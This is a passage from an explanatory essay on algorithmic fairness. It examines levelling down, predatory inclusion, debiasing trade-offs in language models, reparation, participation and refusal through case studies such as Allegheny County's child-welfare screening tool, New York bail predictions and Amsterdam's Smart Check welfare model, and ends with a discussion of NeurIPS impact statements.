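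The conclusion depends on the assumed 75-point gain for repaying and 150-point loss for defaulting. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points, a loan would help anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. If it lowered the score by 300, the borrower's break-even point would be 80%, the same as the bank's in the first case, and every extra loan would do harm on average. The model also treats people who are refused a loan as unaffected, and it measures well-being by credit score, even though a woman who defaults on a car loan may still be better off if the car got her a steady job.

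The bank can also be wrong about p. If it thinks some applicants have a 60% chance of repaying when they have a 75% chance, each extra loan adds about 19 points on average instead of subtracting 15. Liu and colleagues showed that when a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group, fairness rules help in more situations. Theorists of oppression would expect such errors, since people whom banks have long refused have had little chance to build a repayment record.

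### Levelling down

Hampton's imaginary city could equalize its wrongful stops by stopping more innocent white residents. Fairness software can do something similar without anyone requesting it. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down, which means closing a gap by making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else.

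Their example is a program that predicts lung cancer. Say, with invented figures, that it catches 60% of future cases among Black patients and 80% among white patients. Engineers can raise the first figure to 70% by flagging more Black patients whose risk is uncertain, though this leads to some unnecessary scans. If raising it further would cause too many false alarms, they can still make the figures equal by flagging fewer white patients. The program then misses another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient is better off.

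Engineers rarely cause this harm on purpose. True positive rates are equal whether every group's rate is 50% or 90%, and the usual methods pick the equal solution that reduces overall accuracy the least. Changing the model's least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these.

Tests of fairness methods have given different results on how common the problem is. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested existing methods on programs that recognize features such as glasses in photographs of celebrities. Every method reduced accuracy for both men and women, including whichever group was already worse off. Large image models fit their training photographs almost perfectly, so a method has hardly any gap between groups to correct in those photographs. The gap on new photographs seems to shrink because the model gets worse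 in general.

The results are better for tables of facts about people, the kind of data lenders and courts use. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran eight methods on 32 tasks, such as predicting credit risk and reoffending. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose significantly in 55.5% of the 256 combinations and fell in 4.3%, while the privileged group's rate fell in 50.8%.

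Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods are zero-sum and do not level down. By Mittelstadt and colleagues' definition, however, whether a method levels down depends partly on whether the privileged group's losses were necessary. In a follow-up test, Chen and colleagues applied the best method to the disadvantaged group alone. That group gained and the other lost nothing, which suggests that many of the losses were unnecessary. The share of all people who got a favourable decision was only about one percentage point higher than when the method was applied to everyone. A bank may be able to approve one more applicant in every hundred, but an employer with ten vacancies can't hire eleven people, so one group can gain jobs only if the other loses them.

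The disadvantaged group's false positive rate rose in 60.9% of the combinations. Chen and colleagues count this as a benefit because "positive" here means a favourable decision. A false positive usually does benefit a defendant who hopes to avoid jail. But in lending, it means a loan to a borrower who defaults and, under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, loses 150 credit score points.

It is unclear how often systems in use level down. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, the better-off group's rates fell, although the worse-off group gained. They point out that researchers usually report the gap between groups and not each group's rate, so readers can't tell who gained or lost.

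Levelling down can be a legitimate protest when it puts pressure on someone to end the inequality. Benton County, Oregon, once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents took this as support. A developer could likewise withhold an accurate model until it worked for everyone. But a hospital program that quietly misses more tumours puts no such pressure on anyone.

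### The cost of collecting sensitive data

Most fairness methods require data on who belongs to which group, and collecting it burdens small groups most. To test a system equally well on transgender people and on everyone else, an auditor needs about the same number of records from each group. In a city with 5,000 transgender residents and 500,000 others, collecting 1,000 records from each group would take data from one in five transgender residents and one in 500 of the others.

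Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* lists several risks for people whose data is collected, including lost privacy, records that misrepresent them, uses of the data they never agreed to, and more surveillance of their communities. Even a well-meant project can mistreat the people whose data it collects. In 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had sought out homeless Black people in Atlanta, offering $5 gift cards and in some cases hiding what the scans were for. Google wanted its phones to recognize dark-skinned owners reliably and to avoid the kind of failure that Gender Shades had exposed. It suspended the project after the report.

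Refusing to collect demographic data can leave discrimination hidden, which is why Hanna and colleagues want researchers to keep recording race. But companies have a selfish reason not to look, because a company that finds discrimination and has no plan to fix it is easier to sue. Partnership on AI thinks collecting this data is harder to justify when the system itself is the main problem. For example, collecting more data on race to test pre-trial risk scores would draw attention to bias in the scores and away from whether courts should use them at all.

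### Predatory inclusion

Weinberg lists "predatory inclusion" among the main themes in criticism of fairness research. The term means giving a marginalized group access to something once closed to it, but on terms that put the benefits at risk. The sociologists Louise Seamster and Raphaël Charron-Chénier used it in a 2017 article on student debt.

The historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor describes how, after 1968, the US federal government insured mortgages for poor families whom lenders had refused. Estate agents sold many Black buyers overpriced houses in bad repair, and lenders could foreclose on them at little risk because the government covered the loans.

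Liu and colleagues' model helps to explain what went wrong. They prove that a bank that only maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score, but the proof assumes that a default, relative to a repaid loan, hurts the bank more than the borrower. Insurance can reverse that by reducing the bank's losses. If a default costs the bank no more than a repaid loan earns, the bank can expect to profit from lending to anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, including the borrower with a 60% chance, who can expect to lose 15 points.

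An auditor who compared only approval rates would see a success, as in Kasirzadeh's story of Mandy. To detect predatory inclusion, the auditor would also have to compare interest rates, defaults and foreclosures.

### Language models that treat everyone alike

Treating groups identically is sometimes a mistake. A military draft in the United States would apply to men but not to women, so a chatbot that gives both the same answer about being called up misinforms one of them. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) compiled 16,000 questions to test whether ten language models could tell when a difference between groups matters. They found that this ability is distinct from what standard fairness tests measure, and that existing techniques for reducing bias can weaken it. Those models are now old, so current ones may do better.

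Google had run into this problem publicly in February 2024, when its Gemini image generator, which it had tuned to show people of many ethnicities, drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while working on a fix.

Debiasing can also shift a problem from one group to another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four techniques on ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias, such as racial bias, often increased another kind or made the models' text less coherent. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that correcting ordinary prediction models for one characteristic, such as sex, could widen the gap for another, such as race.

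In other cases the harm falls on the group that developers want to protect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, studied techniques that stop models from producing abuse. In the data behind these techniques, African American English and mentions of minority groups tended to be associated with toxicity, so the detoxified models got worse at handling text in that dialect or about those groups. A test that only counted slurs would miss both this fault and the separate problem of covert dialect prejudice that survived later training.

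### Can better methods avoid these harms?

Defenders of fairness methods can reply that particular methods and objectives are at fault, not the whole approach, and there is decent evidence for this. Zietlow and colleagues developed a method that adds artificial photographs of whichever group the program handles worst, and judged it by that group's accuracy instead of by the gap between groups. In a test comparing men and women, accuracy for the worse-off group rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so anyone who looked only at the gap would have rejected the method. In a harder test with four groups, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the gap shrank, though overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

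Mittelstadt and colleagues would require a minimum level of performance for every group instead of equal performance across groups. For example, engineers would require the cancer program to catch at least 75% of future cases in every group, and would then have nothing to gain by making it worse for anyone. On a standard set of American income data, this approach raised the share of favourable decisions for women to the men's level without lowering the men's. However, it reduced overall accuracy more than the usual method did, and the demonstration used the same data that the model had trained on.

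A minimum can still do harm if it is set on the wrong quantity. A minimum approval rate, for example, can push a bank past the point where lending helps, just as an equal rate can. For such cases, Liu and colleagues suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's expected gain while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the invented group of 100, the bank would approve 40 people, and the 20 extra loans would cost it $1,000. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) also focuses on the later effect on people rather than on equal rates. Such methods depend on a good forecast of how a decision will affect the person who receives it, which a bank's records of past approvals may not provide.

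In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) found that some fairness constraints leave certain subgroups significantly worse off. He also describes a system intended from the start to help people, which he worked with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to build. It directs rental assistance to people by contacting them before they ask for it.

Most of the evidence for better methods still comes from existing datasets, such as celebrity photographs and public records of income. It shows that engineers can often avoid a harm once they know about it. But to find out whether equal approval rates hurt its own customers, a bank would have to follow some of the people who got the extra loans and compare them after two years with similar applicants it had refused.

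## Whether to repair a system, share control of it or refuse to build it

Even with a better fairness method, a bank or a public agency still decides what its model is for. Scholars who think in terms of oppression have proposed going further, by rebuilding a system to favour groups harmed in the past, giving the people it affects a share of control over it, or refusing to build it at all.

### Algorithmic reparation

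Davis, Williams and Yang (2022) argue for repair in *Algorithmic Reparation*. They accuse fairness research of "algorithmic idealism", the assumption that society is basically meritocratic and that a model is fair once it ignores or evens out differences between groups. They want models that deliberately send resources to groups deprived by past injustice.

Davis and colleagues give the example of a program that Amazon began developing in 2014 to rank job applicants without considering gender. It was trained on ten years of records from a mostly male workforce, and it lowered the scores of people who had attended women's colleges. Amazon tried to remove such proxies for gender, but the program kept using others and the company retired it. A reparative version would use gender openly and raise the scores of women, transgender and non-binary applicants. If Amazon could not do that, Davis and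 colleagues think it should not use machine learning to hire. In a reparative version of a risk score like COMPAS, a Black defendant would need a higher predicted risk than a white one before a court treated him as dangerous.

In law, reparation normally requires an identifiable wrongdoer and identifiable victims. Davis and colleagues drop that requirement because structural injustice rarely has a single culprit. They acknowledge that some theorists, including Young, dispute this use of the word. Zhang (2023) also notes in *Redress and worldmaking* that philosophers disagree about what reparations are. Davis and Williams (2026) have since developed the proposal into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*.

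The COMPAS proposal mixes correction with compensation. Suppose two groups reoffend equally often, but their recorded rates are 36% and 24% because the police catch more of the reoffenders in the first. A risk threshold one and a half times as high for the heavily policed group only corrects for the skewed records, so anyone who cares about accuracy should accept it. A threshold twice as high would also compensate the group for past injustice, but the court would then treat people from the other group more harshly at the same real risk, which needs a separate moral defence. Nobody knows the catch rates exactly, so people would disagree about where correction ends.

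Compensation also faces a legal obstacle in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. Amazon's reparative program would probably break that law. Davis and colleagues list such laws among the barriers to their proposal, and expect public resistance like that to affirmative action.

### Sharing control, and the critics of participation

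In participatory design, the people a system will affect help decide what it does. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff compared pairs of possible deliveries and chose the better one. The researchers built a small model from each participant's choices and counted each model's output as a vote on where a donation should go. In a test on past donations, this method would have sent food to needier places than the charity's staff had, without longer drives.

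People affected by a system don't always want it gone. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), earlier research found that families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of algorithms.

Communities can also share control by deciding who may use their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from Māori speakers to build its own speech recognition. It refused to give the recordings to technology companies and licenses them only for uses that benefit Māori. Individual consent offers less protection. If 900 of a town's 1,000 residents let a company use their records, the company can make fairly good guesses about the 100 who refused.

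In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing". Companies may get free work out of participants, or hold a workshop mainly to say they consulted people. An agency that asks residents for their views after it has paid for a system will also find it hard to accept a refusal. Sherry Arnstein described the underlying problem in 1969 with a "ladder" of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom, through consultation, to citizen control at the top. Two projects can hold the same number of meetings and pay everyone who attends, yet only one may give those people the power to stop it.

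### The argument for refusal

Refusal, or abolition, is the view that some systems should not exist, however accurate or fair they are. Hampton takes this view of the scores that judges use to predict reoffending. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The institution that would use the model is unjust.
2. The model would make the institution more effective, or make it look more legitimate.
3. A fairer model would leave the injustice in place.
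4. So nobody should build the model.

Governments already ban some machine learning systems. Since February 2025, for example, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because many unjust institutions also do necessary work, and a model might help with that work more than it adds to the injustice. Someone who favours refusal has to show in each case that the harm outweighs the help, or that a better option is available.

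### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone reports suspected child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the screener has also seen a score from 1 to 20. It comes from a model that uses the family's county records, including past referrals and contact with jails and courts, to predict whether the child will be removed from home within two years. Race is not an input. If a household scores above 17 and includes a child aged 16 or under, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides that default. State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, such as physical abuse, whatever the score.

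Critics have good grounds for calling American child protection unjust. About a third of all children, and more than half of Black children, come under investigation by age 18. The system also protects some children from severe abuse, unlike an institution that only punishes.

Eubanks, who had compared such software to the poorhouse, is the tool's best-known critic. In Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, she argued that the county holds data mainly on people who use public services. A rich family that hires a nanny or pays privately for addiction treatment leaves no such record, so the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". It also predicts whether the agency and the courts will remove a child, rather than whether the child will be maltreated. Eubanks thought most of the racial disparity arose earlier, when people reported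 Black families three times as often as white ones. She feared that limiting screeners' discretion would remove a check on the callers' prejudice.

The county disputed parts of Eubanks's account, but one of its officials had told her, "We definitely oversample the poor." In her reply, Eubanks (2018) added that the county itself said screeners dismissed 30% of the highest-risk cases. She took this as a sign of a high error rate, but it could equally mean that staff were correcting the model.

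*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found that choices that looked technical had large effects. The audited tool gives a household the highest score of any child in it. If a caller reports neglect of a five-year-old who scores 5, and the child's fifteen-year-old brother scores 18, the screener sees only a warning that the family is high-risk. Under this rule, the tool labels 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high-risk. The ACLU of Florida reports that a different design could have had a less discriminatory effect with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

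If the tool had made the decisions alone, the racial gap would have grown. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, compared what the screeners did with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child whom the tool rated high-risk:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
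|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The AP reported the same research team's finding that staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. Staff don't seem to have followed the scores more readily for Black families; *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found no such difference. The county never meant the tool to work alone, so the bottom row describes a policy that nobody proposed. It is still a useful warning to any agency that plans to save money by dropping the screeners.

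The top two rows, which show little change in the gap, don't adjust for differences between the cases. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 neglect referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral that involved a Black child. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points, and by 6 points among the highest-scoring referrals, where investigation is usually the default. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by about half, although that estimate is less certain.

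Rittenhouse and colleagues include two of the people who built the tool, and they disclose a financial interest in a company that does similar work. Independent results are similar but less clear. A Stanford evaluation, which Allegheny County DHS summarizes in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), also found smaller gaps, but the county does not mark the reductions in investigations and removals as statistically significant. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another county, access to a similar score reduced racial disparities among low-risk children, though only about 4% of the children there were Black. The estimates for Allegheny have also fallen. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that the tool cut the gap by 83% for the highest-risk referrals and by 73% for removals,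 compared with 65% and 48% in the 2026 study, but the definitions partly differ.

How the gap narrowed matters as much as its size. The share of referrals that screeners dismissed but that ended in removal within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children. Both rates fell by about 0.3 percentage points, which is roughly a tenth of the original rate for Black children and a fifth for white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues consider this consistent with the tool disproportionately adding high-risk white children to the investigations. If so, part of the narrowing resembles levelling down, except that an investigation can rescue a child. Among the highest-scoring families, investigations that did not lead to removal became more common. The study could not observe whether those families received help or only a frightening visit, and knowing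 that would settle much of the dispute.

The evidence weakens the claim that a model must leave injustice in place. Eubanks's fear that less discretion would worsen racial disparities looks mistaken for the tool as staff have used it. The evidence doesn't refute her argument about class, because a study of families already in the county's records can't show how the county would treat rich families who are missing from them. The tool also does nothing about callers who report Black families more often.

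### A model against New York's judges

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial, often on payment of bail. People who can't pay stay in jail although no court has convicted them. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records from 2008 to 2013 to test whether a model could make better release decisions than judges. They mainly measured whether defendants missed a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

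Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated it from released defendants with similar records. They also compared the model with stricter judges, which was possible because some judges are more lenient than others and cases reach them more or less at random. Starting with the people whom lenient judges had released, they used the model to select additional defendants to jail until it was as strict as the stricter judges, and it did better than those judges.

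In their simulation, the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. If judges jail 260 of every 1,000 defendants, a 41.9% reduction would keep about 109 of them out of jail. The model could also reduce the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail while keeping most of these gains.

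This strongly challenges refusal, because a model that frees two in five jailed defendants makes the institution less harmful. But the simulation assumed that judges would follow the model's recommendations. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score, and Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly before judges drifted back towards their old habits. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations for release without money bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores, which widened the racial gap.

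A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge the score in some cases and withheld it in others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that the score made little difference overall to the judge's decisions. A later analysis of the trial found that following the score alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's. The Wisconsin score was simple and based on a few facts about a defendant's record, so the result doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues' richer model. But it does show that we can learn little from a simulation about the scores courts use.

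New Jersey achieved the large reduction that the simulation predicted. In 2017 it nearly abolished money bail and introduced a risk score, and its pretrial jail population at the end of 2018 was 44% lower than three years earlier. The change in bail rules, rather than the risk score, may account for most of the fall, part of which came before 2017. Thousands fewer Black people were in jail in 2018 than in 2012, but they made up 54% of the jail population in both years. A model only ranks defendants, and legislators and judges still decide how many to jail.

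Bail therefore gives mixed support to the argument for refusal. It is hard to deny that jailing people for being poor is unjust, and an accurate score does not change that. But the field evidence gives little reason to think that scores have made courts much more effective at jailing people. Scores may have made jail look more scientific, and a survey experiment could test whether they make the public or defendants accept detention more readily. More than a hundred civil rights groups opposed the scores in a 2018 statement, and the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted them, withdrew its support in 2020.

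### Amsterdam's Smart Check

After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Amsterdam set out to build a welfare model that would avoid the same mistakes. Officials there can investigate welfare applicants by requesting bank statements or visiting their homes, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The model, Smart Check, would pick which applications to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

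The safeguards were unusually thorough. The engineers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and limited it to 15 features, leaving out gender, nationality, age and postal codes. Staff carried out human rights and data protection assessments, tested for bias, and consulted the city's data protection officer and the firm Deloitte. An official would check every flag before a full investigation began.

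The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates. The engineers dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's criticism. But the council opposed the whole project, and in March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway. This was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because the council could help improve the model but had no power to stop the project.

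In the first test, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city had chosen this share as its fairness metric because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Another metric pointed in the opposite direction, since 39.6% of the Dutch people flagged had done nothing wrong, compared with 33.3% of the others. The engineers gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which closed most of the gap by nationality, though it widened one between parents and other applicants. They then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023. The table shows which groups faced more wrongful flags at each stage:

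| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Adjusted model, in tests | Little difference | Men |
| Adjusted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but the numbers may be small, so the gap could be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for instance, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated both equally. The other failures were clearer. The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and it was hardly better at finding the ones that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants.

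The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot. The official later explained that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been hard to justify. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The model's entry in a public register of algorithms, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, now lists it as out of use. The entry still claims that the model treats most groups more equally than staff do and is better at judging which applications to investigate.

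One pilot with a badly set cut-off can't prove that such systems can't be fair, though Amsterdam's is sometimes taken as proof. The city stopped because of bias and poor results, not because it thought welfare investigations were unjust, so it didn't accept the argument for refusal either. The case weakens one premise of that argument, that a model makes an institution more effective, because this model didn't. It supports another, that a fairer model would leave the injustice in place. Even a perfect Smart Check would not have changed what council members and other advocates complained about: benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, having to document every change in their lives, and officials who distrusted them.

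### What replaces a model that nobody builds

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on its staff's biases but has postponed it several times. Oregon's child-welfare agency stopped using an algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of concerns about race. Screeners in those states still have to decide whom to investigate, and nobody can directly inspect how they reach those decisions.

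Supporters of refusal reply that there are other options besides a model and an unaided official. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Eubanks would guarantee everyone a basic standard of living instead of getting better at rationing help. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that poverty is a cause of child maltreatment and not only correlated with it, so such a guarantee could directly affect child protection.

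Text-message reminders are a cheaper option for courts. In New York City, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that reminders cut missed court dates by 21% among people summoned for minor offences. That is close to the 24.7% reduction in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, though for less serious cases, and the reminders did not require predicting who was dangerous.

The reply works well where an alternative is ready. A court can send reminders next month, and Amsterdam could have spent its €500,000 on staff to help applicants with their paperwork. It works less well in Allegheny County, where somebody has to answer the hotline tonight and a basic income for every family may be decades away. Until then, if the tool slightly reduces racial disparities and identifies a few more children in danger, refusing it would harm some children, including Black children.

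## The case for assessing social impact before releasing a method

When Amsterdam's engineers tried to correct Smart Check, they gave some past cases more weight in training, a technique that researchers had published years earlier. Those researchers couldn't have known about Amsterdam, but they could have guessed that somebody would try the technique on decisions about welfare, credit or crime. Some scholars therefore want researchers to examine the social effects of a fairness method before they release it, rather than leave that to whoever uses it.

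### Carey and Wu's call

Carey and Wu end their survey of fairness metrics by calling on researchers to be "intimately aware" of a fairness method's philosophical, social and legal ties, and of how it will affect the marginalized community it is supposed to protect, before they release it. For a method that equalizes loan approvals, researchers would need to know what idea of equality it assumes, whether a lender could legally use it, and what happens to the people who get the extra loans.

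Much of the reasoning comes from Hampton, including the objection to the word "bias". Carey and Wu, however, admit to using "algorithmic bias" freely, and offer their remarks as a critique, not a request to change the field's vocabulary.

Carey and Wu are more demanding about power. They question whether the people who design a fairness method should also choose what it optimizes, as they normally do. They suggest asking oppressed groups what they need, and looking first at what already works in their communities. The developers of a lending method might learn, for example, that local borrowers worry more about interest rates than refusals. But Carey and Wu don't specify how much awareness of social impact is enough, who should check it, or what researchers should do if they expect a bad effect.

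### An earlier proposal for peer review

In a 2018 blog post for the Association for Computing Machinery called *It's Time to Do Something*, Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers check whether computing papers discuss likely harms as well as benefits. Authors would have to disclose the harms, and ideally suggest research or policies that might reduce them, but they would not have to prove that the benefits were larger.

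Influential machine learning papers seldom assessed social impact. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm. Authors mostly justified their work by qualities such as performance, efficiency and novelty. The study doesn't measure how much harm the papers caused, and some may have had none worth discussing. But other researchers build most on highly cited papers like these.

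In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) began requiring an impact statement in every paper and pointed authors to Hecht and colleagues' proposal.

### The argument and the objections to it

The case for a duty to assess has four premises:

1. Other people will reuse a published method, in ways its authors can partly foresee.
2. The authors know the method's limits better than anyone else.
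3. Once they have released it, they can't easily take it back.
4. The people it will affect have no earlier chance to object.

If all four are true, the authors should find out what they reasonably can about a method's effects before releasing it. This rests on an ordinary idea about blame. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who calls it reckless to go ahead despite an unreasonable risk, and negligent to fail to foresee and reduce one.

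Researchers who work on theory tend to reject the first premise. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers about the NeurIPS requirement. Some, including one who wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," thought their work was so far from any application that they could only guess at its effects.

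That complaint is fair for work such as a proof that an algorithm eventually settles on an answer. NeurIPS's current guidance sensibly distinguishes work with a direct path to harm from work without one. Authors who improve a general technique for training neural networks need not point out that it could help somebody make deepfakes, but authors who improve image generators might reasonably do so. Fairness methods are usually more like image generators, because their authors name the kinds of group they want to protect and often test the method on records of loans, incomes or arrests, so they already have some idea of where people will use it.

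The second premise is true of technical limits but not of social ones. Some of the survey's respondents did not feel "qualified to address the broader impact" of their work. An engineer may know exactly when a method fails but nothing about how a welfare office runs. That is a good reason to get help with the assessment rather than skip it. For example, the engineer may know that the method needs accurate records of people's race, while a welfare claimant knows that many people leave that box on the form blank. They need both facts to see that the method won't work there. Yet of the 37 respondents who had submitted a paper, 31 wrote the statement without help from anyone but their co-authors.

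Critics of the third premise can argue that it is better to wait until a method is in use, when its effects are easier to study. Most published methods are probably never used outside research, so assessing all of them would waste effort. Authors can also publish corrections later, and software companies can update their toolkits.

Withdrawal doesn't work very well, however. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined two large image datasets of people that had been withdrawn by their creators after criticism. Researchers kept using copies of them and new datasets derived from them. A method may be even harder to withdraw, because anyone who has read the paper can reimplement it.

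Requiring an impact statement also wastes less time than it seems to. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions in 2020. If each statement had taken two hours, longer than the vast majority of the survey's respondents spent, the total would be about 18,000 hours, or ten people working full time for a year. That is a lot of time to spend on text that may help nobody, but it is very little beside the months of work behind each paper. Following real borrowers for two years would take far more work, and it would be unreasonable to expect that of every author. Liu and colleagues took a middle course, using a simple model and existing data to find that equal approval rates can lower borrowers' credit scores.

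The fourth premise is the weakest as it stands, because people can still object later, when a bank or city decides to use the method. The harm depends heavily on that decision, and some places legally require an assessment at that stage. But objections made then can come too late to matter, as Amsterdam's Participation Council found.

But a statement by five engineers gives welfare claimants no additional say. If the worry is that affected people cannot object early, the remedy is to consult them, as Carey and Wu suggest. Disclosure alone helps only if someone who can speak for them reads the paper.

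A duty to assess social impact might also discourage research on sensitive subjects. A researcher who wants to study how models treat transgender people could pick a safer topic to avoid writing about the risks, and transgender people would be worse off. There is little evidence on whether this happens. Submissions to NeurIPS rose by more than a third in the year the requirement began, but the field was growing quickly anyway, and a rising total could hide a move away from sensitive subjects. The danger is greatest if reviewers can reject a paper because of harms disclosed in it. Hecht and colleagues emphasized disclosure to avoid that.

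A simpler argument for assessing fairness methods avoids most of these disputes. Authors who present a method as protecting Black borrowers are making a claim about what happens to those borrowers. If the method produces extra loans that push many of them into default, or closes the gap between groups only by making the model worse for everyone, the claim is false. Checking it is therefore part of testing the method, just as checking whether patients recover is part of testing a drug. Authors who don't want to check can limit their claim to saying that the method equalizes a rate.

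### A year of impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to discuss the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work, good and bad, in a statement that didn't count towards the page limit. Authors who saw no foreseeable consequences could say so. NeurIPS told authors that reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that they could reject one on ethical grounds. This confused people. Among respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey who had submitted papers, almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements, and more than 75% believed reviewers ignored them. The survey was small and open to anyone who saw it online, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole conference.

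Nanayakkara and colleagues put the accepted papers in random order and read the statements until new ones stopped adding much, which took 300. They sorted what the authors had written into themes, including these:

| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Employment | 6% |

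The most common theme was efficiency, a technical virtue that some authors praised without explaining who would benefit. About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, though often only by naming a field such as health care. Authors who wrote about bias did not always make clear whether they meant discrimination or a statistical skew, which gives some support to Hampton's complaint about the word.

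The best impact statements were specific. In one, researchers who had developed a planning algorithm for community health workers warned that it might encourage health services to replace the workers' visits with automated calls. Other researchers wrote a page about benefits and a line of caution, or declared that nobody would be at a disadvantage. Only 24% of the statements indicated who should act to prevent harm.

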